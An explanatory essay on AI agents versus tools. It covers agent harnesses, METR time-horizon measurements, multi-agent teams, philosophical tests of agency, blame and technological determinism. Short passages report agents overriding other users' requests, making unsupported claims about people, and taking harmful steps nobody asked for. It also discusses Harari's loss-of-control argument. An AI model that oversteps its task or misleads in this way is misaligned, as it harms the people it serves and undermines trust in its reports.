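# Can the shift from AI tools to AI agents be steered toward good outcomes?

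## The question and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses among actions and carries them out over many steps with limited human direction. A tool is an artefact that does something only as part of a person's action, toward that person's end. A spell-checker, for example, is a tool because it underlines a word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it. An AI agent told to fix a fault in some software might read the code, run the tests, edit several files, run the tests again and submit the change. The programmer who gave the instruction supplied the goal and may look over the result, but made none of the decisions in between.

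For most of history, tools extended what people could perceive and do, and people decided how to use them. Some writers see the spread of AI agents as a change in who acts in the world, although philosophers disagree about what is required for agency, the capacity to act toward goals. If it is such a change, the practical question is whether anyone can steer it toward good outcomes.

### How an AI agent works

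In the standard account of artificial intelligence, an agent perceives its environment through sensors, decides what to do, and acts through actuators to do well on some measure of performance. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, traces that account to the symbolic AI of the 1950s. Each action changes what the agent perceives next, so perceiving, deciding and acting form a loop. A thermostat runs this loop with one reading and one switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple.

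For the software fault, the agent first perceives a bug report and the files it mentions. It decides that a date-handling function is the likely cause, and acts by running a test on that function. The test passes, and this new observation leads the agent to drop its first guess and look elsewhere. A fixed script would have changed the date function even though the test passed.

In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. The model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, and a single call to it only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, which *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a search engine. When the model's reply contains a tool request, the harness runs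 the command, adds the output to a record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so this record serves as its memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long jobs also need notes in files or a database. The cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the job as finished, a limit on time or text is reached, or a person steps in.

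*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), published in November 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a fairly complete description of the components of a multi-agent system. Each agent had ordinary tools: a command line, a file editor, software for checking mathematical proofs, a private branch of a shared code repository, and access to a common database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine with no internet access, and a separate classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

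Ferreira doubts that such parts add up to an agent on their own. A memory can store facts with nothing to determine when they matter, and a workflow can execute its steps efficiently while ignoring risk. Ferreira's theory, which rests on argument rather than experiments, is that a system is an agent only if five things together organise its behaviour: perception, intent, a weighing of what matters now, constraint, and feedback. Ferreira adds that most current agents start only when something triggers them, such as a request or a schedule. People therefore have limited control during a task but much more control over whether there is one. Ferreira would call a coding agent working for a developer "delegated", because someone holds a mandate over it and can revoke it, whereas no one holds such a mandate over an "autonomous" agent.

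### Three claims about agents and choices

It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. AI changes who acts in the world.
2. The results depend on choices by developers, societies and individuals, and not on the technology alone.
3. People can make those choices well enough to matter.

AI agents could be actors in the full sense even if nobody's choices affected the outcome. Choices would have no effect if one of the stronger forms of technological determinism were true. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, largely regardless of what people want. Outcomes can also depend on choices even if AI never becomes more than a tool. For example, nobody thinks the lead added to petrol was an actor, but how much lead people breathed depended heavily on governments' decisions to allow it and later to ban it. Those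 decisions eventually led to a good outcome, so claims 2 and 3 can both be true when claim 1 is false.

Results may also depend on choices that nobody can make well. A company's decision to release a model could greatly change the next fifty years, even if nobody could tell beforehand whether the change would be for better or worse. In that case, claim 2 is true and claim 3 is false. Claim 3 cannot be true if claim 2 is false, because nobody can improve the result by choosing well if choices do not affect it.

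Evidence for one claim may therefore give little support to another. If a team of agents proves a theorem, that is evidence about who acts, but it is almost no evidence about whether a parliament could influence the shift from tools to agents.

### What counts as steering

Steering is action that makes a better large-scale outcome more likely than it would have been otherwise, and that people take for that purpose. Deliberately raising the probability from 50 to 52 per cent counts, but a lucky accident does not, however large its benefit. Zhao and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a user redirecting an agent in the middle of a run.

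Four conditions have to hold:

1. More than one outcome is open.
2. Some person or group can affect which one occurs.
3. That person or group can tell which is better.
4. The effect lasts.

These conditions are an analytic device of this reference, useful for locating disagreements, and not an established definition from the literature.

A hypothetical case shows how each condition can fail. Suppose a government considers requiring human approval for every large payment an AI agent proposes. If all banks would require approval anyway, only one outcome was possible and the rule changes nothing. If customers can move to agents hosted abroad, other outcomes are possible but this government cannot bring them about. Even if it can, approval may stop some fraud but may also lead clerks to approve hundreds of payments a day without reading them. Officials who cannot tell which effect is larger cannot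 know whether the rule will help. Finally, the next government may repeal the rule, leaving banking as it would have been without it.

People who deny that steering is possible may be rejecting different conditions for it. A determinist denies that several outcomes are open, or that anyone can select among them. A sceptic about forecasting can accept both and deny only that anyone knows which outcome is better. How long an effect must last varies with the issue. Ten years may be plenty for a payments rule but very short when the issue is whether people keep control of their governments.

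### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual yardstick for the length of task an agent can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same set. They then estimated each model's time horizon: the human working time of tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. The calculation fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time t rises:

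P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The numbers a and b differ from model to model. The chance is one half when a = b log t, so the horizon is t = e^(a/b).

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), date from November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal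 gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of a week measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

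The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test then contained few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

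A larger reservation is that most of the tasks are self-contained software problems with results a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI has tried models on its own routine work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme in October. Newer models followed within weeks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six in the next round met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

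Figures from inside OpenAI are similarly mixed, with agents that can sometimes do several days' work but may still fail at tasks that take a few hours. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later the company released success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

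Naam (2026) draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's, and that the gap is growing. Because the comparison is between tidy test problems and messy work, it gives good reason not to treat the benchmark trend as a forecast of what agents will do in an office next year, but little reason to doubt the trend on the tests themselves.

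An agent can also control a robot, working with camera images and motor commands instead of files and typed commands. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in prerelease testing. This result describes performance on tests, not how many robots such models control.

Teams of agents have grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Martin describes a second run in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. To start, Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that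 the earlier team had proved.

The proof suited a team of agents because they all had the same goal and a computer could check each piece. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, and do worse as peers with separate goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday cases of separate goals, using simulated users who shared, for instance, a computing budget or a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Simple changes helped. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results with the shared budget, and more of the failed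 food orders succeeded when the software stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

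## Whether AI systems are agents or tools

A coding agent chooses its own steps toward a goal that someone else gave it. People who accept that description still disagree about whether such a system is really an agent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, says that AI is an agent, not a tool. Margaryan (2025) replies in *AI is not an agent* that it is a tool. They disagree partly because "agent" has no settled meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found that definitions of agentic AI still vary.

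### Five tests of agency

The loosest test is the standard definition in computer science, which counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, even a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares the version in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook with six later definitions, several of which require more. One requires a system to pursue its own agenda. Another requires it to keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Russell and Norvig treat autonomy separately, as a matter of degree. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A thermostat therefore has very little, because it relies on its designer for everything except the current temperature.

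Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
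- Goal-directedness: the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the user might be unable to choose which papers it treated as relevant. Chan and colleagues don't consider running unattended enough to give a system agency. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so the paper classes them as autonomous but without agency.

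Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat agency as a matter of degree, scoring systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy runs from acting only as the principal (the person or people the system acts for) dictates to performing every task without oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality runs from no competence to competence across the full range of human cognitive tasks. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reached only through people. A program that recommends trades and a program that executes them may contain the same model but differ in efficacy. None of the four dimensions requires mental states like a person's.

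*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) calls these dimensions intrinsic and contrasts them with the external characteristics that Chan and colleagues use. The contrast is not very sharp, because efficacy depends heavily on the environment and the tools people give a system.

Under the yes-or-no test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), agents are systems that would change their way of choosing if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe fails, even though it blocks the water perfectly, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

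Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes left or right and ends up where it meant to with probability p; otherwise it slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right square with probability q, and otherwise in the left. The chance of getting the cheese is:

- going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
- going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so going right is better whenever this product is positive. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, the two percentages swap. A mouse that learns of the move and starts going left is an agent by this test. The experimenter can establish this by moving the cheese and watching the mouse, without assuming anything about its mind.

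Many machines pass the causal test only when their design process is counted as part of the system. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold rooms. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For most systems that learn by trial and error, Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns.

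A fourth test, from List (2024), *Can AI systems have free will?*, is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, meaning one that acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. (For free will, List also requires a choice between real alternatives and control over the resulting action.) The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts anything as an intentional system if ascribing beliefs and goals to it yields plenty of useful predictions. List is more cautious and treats a good explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency.

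One objection to calling a language model an agent is that it may be a "stochastic parrot", a program whose outputs fit its inputs statistically and which gives different users inconsistent answers. List replies that training a system to predict text may produce internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction. In support, List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned consistent representations of space and time, including individual neurons that encode coordinates. This is better evidence for something like beliefs than for something like desires, since a system could represent the world accurately without having goals. To the objection that an AI system is only an algorithm, List answers that a person is also a biophysical system, and that a correct description of someone's neurons does not invalidate an explanation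 of why they voted as they did.

Margaryan's definition of an agent is the strictest, requiring forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. The psychologist Albert Bandura used essentially the same four features to define human agency. Roughly, such an agent anticipates outcomes, commits to plans, regulates its own conduct while carrying them out, and examines its own thoughts and motives. Margaryan holds that current machines have none of the four features.

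### The tests applied to five cases

The numerical scores below for the chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5), the car (a Waymo) and the coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Current agents would probably score higher. Many of the other entries apply a published definition to a case that the source does not cover, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Case | Perceives and acts | Underspecified, direct, goal-directed, plans ahead | Autonomy / efficacy / goal complexity / generality | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Best explained by beliefs and goals | Forethought, intention, self-regulation, self-reflection |
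|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Direct, but with every response fixed in advance | 1 / 3 / 1 / 1 | Only together with its designers | No | No |
| Chatbot | Barely: text in, text out | Underspecified, but works through its user | 2 / 2 / 3 / 3 | Partly, within a conversation | Disputed | No |
| Driverless car | Yes | High on the first three; plans one trip at a time | 4 / 4 / 4 / 2 | For changes it can detect, such as a slippery road | Probably | No |
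| Coding agent | Yes | High on all four | 3 / 3 / 4 / 3 | Largely, within a task | Probably | No, for Margaryan; others could argue for the first and third |
| Corporation | Yes, through its staff | High, except that people carry out its actions | Scale not meant for it | Yes | Yes | Only through its members |

Under the scoring rules, the thermostat gets a 3 for efficacy because it has a small effect on a physical environment. That is the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and higher than that of ChatGPT-3.5, which affects the world only through its users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these values as heuristics, and this odd ranking is a good reason not to add the four scores together.

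A coding agent is hard to classify with the causal test. The model inside it no longer learns, so it resembles the finished policies that generally fail the test. But Kenton and colleagues say that people pass partly because someone can tell them that an action now has different consequences. The same is true of a coding agent. If it is told that the delete command on this machine now moves files to an archive, it can change its plan without any retraining. This could be described as a change in the rule by which the agent chooses actions in this task, or as the same fixed program receiving a different text. The first description suits the purpose of the test better, since Kenton and colleagues want to detect systems that influence the world in a goal-directed way.

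A chatbot and a coding agent may well run on the same model. They differ in the surrounding software, which either shows the model's output to a person or carries it out. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it has written, while an agent can break into a website directly. Whether AI is an agent therefore has no single answer, even for one model.

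On most of the tests, a corporation is more clearly an agent than any machine in the table. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also accept that an organised group of agents can itself act as an agent. They recommend replacing the single question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both rank low on this profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent, provided one keeps its limits in mind.

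### Harari's argument

Harari has made the case in several interviews and talks, with different illustrations. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the record of a session at Davos, AI is a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or to commit murder. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), the contrast is with nuclear energy, which produces cheap electricity or mass death depending on what people decide. Set out in steps, the argument is:

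1. A tool does nothing until a person decides what to do with it.
2. Every earlier technology was a tool. People decided what the printing press printed and which cities the atom bomb destroyed.
3. AI can make decisions by itself.
4. Anything that makes decisions by itself is an agent and not a tool.
5. So AI is an agent, and it is the first technology to be one.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "by itself", which has to mean the same thing in every step. If it means acting without consulting anyone, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating, premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false, because people have lived with self-regulating machines for a long time. If it means deciding what to aim at, as a knife would if it chose between salad and murder, premise 2 is true but premise 3 is doubtful, because people still supply most of the aims. For example, a driverless taxi picks the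 lane, but the passenger names the destination. Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their paper, describe the goals of current AI agents as mostly set from outside, with the systems free to form sub-goals and plans.

Some writers would defend premise 3 in the stronger sense. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes agentic AI as able to represent, evaluate and revise its own goals, and calls this a "reconstitution of agency itself". But the paper is theoretical, and the systems it cites, such as AutoGPT and Reflexion, mainly break a given task into parts and criticise their own attempts, which is revising the means to a goal rather than the goal itself. Even so, pursuing a sub-goal can do as much damage as pursuing a final goal, and AI agents have sometimes taken harmful steps that nobody asked for while carrying out a task they were given.

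Harari is roughly right on a reading between these two. A coding agent chooses from an open-ended range of actions that its designers could not have listed in advance, in situations they did not foresee. Thermostats and printing presses never did that. On this reading, the difference from earlier technology is real but a matter of degree, and it applies much better to a coding agent than to some of Harari's own examples. A program that scores loan applications makes the decision only because a bank has connected the score to the approval.

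Something can be an agent and still be used, which is a separate problem for Premise 4. At Davos, Harari compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who took over the country after the British king Vortigern supposedly invited them to fight the Picts and the Scots. The comparison works only because mercenaries are agents whom somebody employs. Defining "tool" to exclude anything that chooses its own actions would avoid the problem, but then calling AI "not a tool" would add nothing to calling it an agent.

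Even if AI systems are agents, it does not follow that people could lose control of them. Harari's warning about losing control rests on a further claim, made in the conversation The Nerve published, that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. That claim is about intelligence, not agency, and would need its own defence. Harari's account of the atom bomb suggests a different view of power, in which experts in physics usually take orders from experts in ideology, whose advantage is that they can get large numbers of people to cooperate.

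### Animals, bureaucracies and markets

Harari's claim of novelty covers only technology, and people have long lived with useful non-human agents. They have bred and trained dogs to herd sheep for thousands of years. A sheepdog perceives the flock, chooses its own path around it and changes course when a ewe bolts, all for a shepherd who could not specify each movement. It passes every test in the table except perhaps the last. Owners have also long been liable for what their animals do.

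Bureaucracies come closer to what worries Harari, who describes states, churches, armies and corporations as something like organisms held together by information. A tax office is far more powerful than any dog, and it can reach a decision that no individual in it chose or would defend. But a bureaucracy acts through people, and each of them can refuse, delay, leak or resign. AI agents can take over these people's work, which leaves fewer chances to refuse, even if nobody intended that.

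In *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, Neely (2026) summarises a talk in which Harari develops this connection. Harari says that a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by sending documents through the financial system, and that AI is good at documents. Neely finds much of the talk speculative but accepts one point that does not depend on a forecast. Once an organisation connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system has institutional power "whether or not anyone calls it an agent".

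People can lose control of an outcome even when no agent is in charge of it, as happens in markets. When thousands of households try to sell their homes at once, the price falls even though none of them wants it to. Prices respond to changed circumstances, but the market as a whole, unlike its traders, has no goals that anyone could change by persuasion or new instructions. The danger of losing control to AI may therefore begin before the systems become agents.

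*From the logic of coordination* traces software agents to programs of the 1990s that managed workflows and negotiated with one another, some with explicit data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. It also acknowledges a warning that the field may be repeating earlier work. But a current coding agent combines features that earlier cases did not. It works across many kinds of task, no person has to carry out its steps, and its owner can quickly make many copies of it, which isn't possible with a good sheepdog. Anthropic, for example, ran a thousand agents on a single proof.

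### Margaryan's reply and the question of blame

Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, sorts talk about AI into three framings. The first, which includes Harari's remark, treats AI as a competitor that displaces people. The second treats it as a collaborator, in phrases such as "hybrid intelligence". Margaryan objects that collaborators need comparable status, including the capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility, and that current AI lacks this. The third, which Margaryan defends, treats AI as an advanced tool that people use for their own purposes and should keep firmly under control.

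Two arguments support the third framing. The first is that AI lacks the four features of human agency. The second is that talk of machine agency misdescribes who gains power. Margaryan, following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, holds that the agency individuals lose passes to the people who design and control the machines, although the competitor framing makes it appear to pass to the machines themselves. If a company uses software to refuse someone a loan, saying that "the AI decided" leaves out whoever chose the software, set its approval threshold and removed the option to appeal.

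The first argument depends on an assumption Margaryan shares with Harari, that AI must be either an agent or a tool. A dog probably does not examine its own motives, and a small child does so only a little, yet neither is a tool. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, report a similar objection from the philosophers Symons and Abumusab, who argue that standards based on adult human thought risk excluding children. Margaryan also gives no evidence that machines lack all four features. Coding agents write plans, check results against them and correct their own mistakes, which at least outwardly resembles forethought and self-regulation. It is much harder to tell whether they commit to anything or have motives to examine.

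The second argument can succeed even if the first fails. Timaite and Castelle supply a motive for the concealment. Companies benefit if the public believes that the model acted, because they may later want to avoid blame. Their evidence comes from how AI researchers have written about agency since the 1990s. It shows how companies could use this language to avoid blame, but not that any company has escaped liability by doing so.

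Chan and colleagues anticipated the objection and accept nearly all of it. They agree that treating AI as human-like mystifies the technology and hides the labour behind it, but they deny that recognising agency in a system shifts any responsibility onto it. A company can be responsible for a system that selects its own actions, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee's own choices cause harm. They add that refusing to recognise agency is also risky, because people who think AI cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

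Calling an AI system a tool can also help a company avoid blame. The maker of a hammer is not usually responsible for what a customer does with it, so a developer who calls its product a tool may be implying that the user is responsible. Lorente and colleagues describe a tendency in the literature on autonomy to shift responsibility from the operator toward the developer as a system becomes more independent. If the law did the same, calling a system an agent would make its developer liable for more.

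Little evidence exists on how people assign blame. Chan and colleagues cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba in which respondents placed moral responsibility mainly on developers and not on fictional AI robots. This is weak evidence against the fear that calling AI systems agents lets companies escape blame. They also cite work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that people in emergencies would follow a robot into further danger because they assumed capable designers were behind its behaviour, so remembering the designers does not always make people more careful.

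The comparison with employers is limited because software, unlike an employee, can't be sued or imprisoned. The law therefore has to divide all the responsibility among the developer, the business deploying the system and the user. Negligence is hard to prove when none of them could have foreseen the particular act, and some philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Goetze, whom Chan and colleagues cite on this point, argues that designers must answer for the outcome however autonomous the system is.

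Margaryan's worry would be strongest if governments made AI systems legal persons, a possibility that Harari raised with leaders at Davos. A system with that status could own property and file lawsuits, and a company might be able to leave its liabilities with a program that had no money. But legislatures can withhold legal personhood from an AI system even if it passes all five tests. They gave it to corporations for practical reasons, without first settling whether corporations have intentions.

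### Agency as a judgement by observers

Timaite and Castelle have a deeper objection to Chan and colleagues, which would also apply to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They hold that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property inside an individual. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", because there is no quantity to increase. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

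Anthropologists have observed attributions of agency in the grammar of some languages. In English, "the boy" has the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Languages with ergative marking use different forms for the two. In Samoan, for example, a speaker's choice of form can reveal whom the speaker regards as having acted. People also differ in whether they attribute agency to AI. Timaite and Castelle cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who had talked with a chatbot described it as agent-like in a questionnaire and others did not.

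This criticism is right about the overall comparison. Chan and colleagues give no rule for weighing a system that plans far ahead but needs approval for every action against one that acts freely but cannot plan. Someone has to decide which matters more, and an insurer, an engineer and a customer may decide differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores involve the same kind of decision, as the thermostat's efficacy score of 3 shows.

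The criticism is less convincing when applied to the individual properties that make up agency. Whether a payment went through before anyone approved it does not depend on the observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals with a measure much like METR's time horizon. If that horizon doubles, something has increased, even if observers disagree about whether to call it agency. Calling a system "more agentic" therefore combines facts that people can count with a judgement about how much each fact matters.

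### Which disagreements change what to do

One way to find the verbal disagreements is to stop using the words "agent" and "tool". The question of whether a thermostat is an agent then disappears, since everyone agrees about what thermostats do. So does much of the dispute between Margaryan and Chan et al. Both want people to answer for what AI does, and Margaryan could accept that a coding agent picks which files to edit. They would still disagree about which word misleads the public more. That question is worth testing experimentally, but the answer hardly affects how a hospital should supervise its software.

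Other questions apply whether a system is called an agent or a tool. Neely asks which decisions a system can trigger without human sign-off, and who can contest the outcome when it is wrong. The answers determine where an organisation needs approvals, records and a person with the authority to override the system. These answers can differ between departments that use the same model.

Whether a system adapts also affects which safeguards will work. Blocking one route stops a program that can follow only that route, but a system that passes the causal test may find another, so its operators need to limit what it can reach instead of listing forbidden steps. Kenton and colleagues describe a case where the test changes a judgment about safety. A recommendation system might learn to push users toward extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward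 the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. But if engineers built that model from past click data, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. The system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although the usual diagram of the design suggests that it has no incentive to do so.

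Who sets an AI system's goals also matters. When people set them, clearer instructions and firmer constraints can prevent many failures. These measures would help much less if the system formed final goals of its own, and a developer who expected this would have reason to test for it before release.

Calling AI an agent or a tool does not settle whether people can control where the technology goes. Harari, who calls AI an agent, told the London audience in October 2026 that people were still in control and could remain so if they made the right decisions. Margaryan calls it a tool but warns that people may come to depend both on it and on the logic built into it.

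## Who controls technological change

Scholars debated whether people control technology long before AI agents existed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, several prominent writers described technology as a force with a direction of its own. A later generation of historians and sociologists studied particular inventions closely and found people arguing, guessing and changing their minds. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a thesis on the dispute and published a paper from it in 2015. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he argues that each side was largely right about what it studied, and that competition between groups connects the two views.

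### Autonomous technology and its critics

The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote about *la technique*, meaning efficient methods of every kind, from machines to ways of running an office. He thought people make choices, but under so much pressure to take the most efficient option that the choices are hardly theirs. Lewis Mumford, an American critic, wrote of "the Machine", a social order that people serve as cogs. The political theorist Langdon Winner also described technology as autonomous, and he worried that a society that keeps adopting inventions before anyone understands the last one may drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". If Winner's worry is correct, many outcomes are open but nobody is choosing among them, whereas in Ellul's version only one is really open.

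The evidence that technological change has a direction comes mostly from long-run patterns. The number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily for decades (Moore's law) that engineers could predict it years ahead. Germany and Japan returned to roughly their pre-war growth paths soon after the devastation of the Second World War. Some technologies also seem bound to come before others, since it is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal. Dafoe adds that people did not want all of the long-run trends. The spread of farming probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, which is difficult to explain if history is just the sum of what people try to achieve.

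Patterns like these are suggestive but don't show what causes them. Moore's law, for example, held partly because people deliberately kept to a schedule. The chip industry published roadmaps setting out what suppliers had to achieve and by when.

Social constructivism is the view that people's interests, ideas and decisions shape which technologies develop and what they do. Constructivists object that "technology" in the older accounts is an abstraction that historians never find in the archives. The bicycle is one of their standard examples. In the 1870s, athletic young men rode high-wheelers, which were fast and dangerous, while designers tried out safer machines for everyone else. Nobody knew that the low, chain-driven bicycle would become the standard. When the air-filled tyre appeared in the late 1880s, its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it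 until riders who used it began to win. Constructivists use this example to show that the "best" design depends on who is judging, but it also gives some support to the older accounts, because races settled the argument about the tyre.

Constructivists often object on moral grounds too. They hold that a manager who installs a harmful machine is still responsible for doing so, even if he says competitors left him no choice. Dotson (2015) describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised, and examines how citizens come to see a technology as unavoidable. Critics now make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. If everyone talks as though it is certain to arrive, they argue, fewer people will consider what else they could build. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need to know where equal forces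 will counteract their efforts. A claim of inevitability can be true even if it suits the person making it.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that how much control people have over a technological system depends on its age. They can reshape a young system fairly easily. Once companies have invested in it, engineers have trained on it and customers have bought equipment that fits it, the system has what Hughes called momentum, and changing course becomes expensive. In Japan, for example, Tokyo's early generators came from Germany and ran at 50 hertz, while Osaka's came from the United States and ran at 60. The country still uses both frequencies, though neither is clearly better. Because of this split, western Japan could send only a little of its spare power to the east after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

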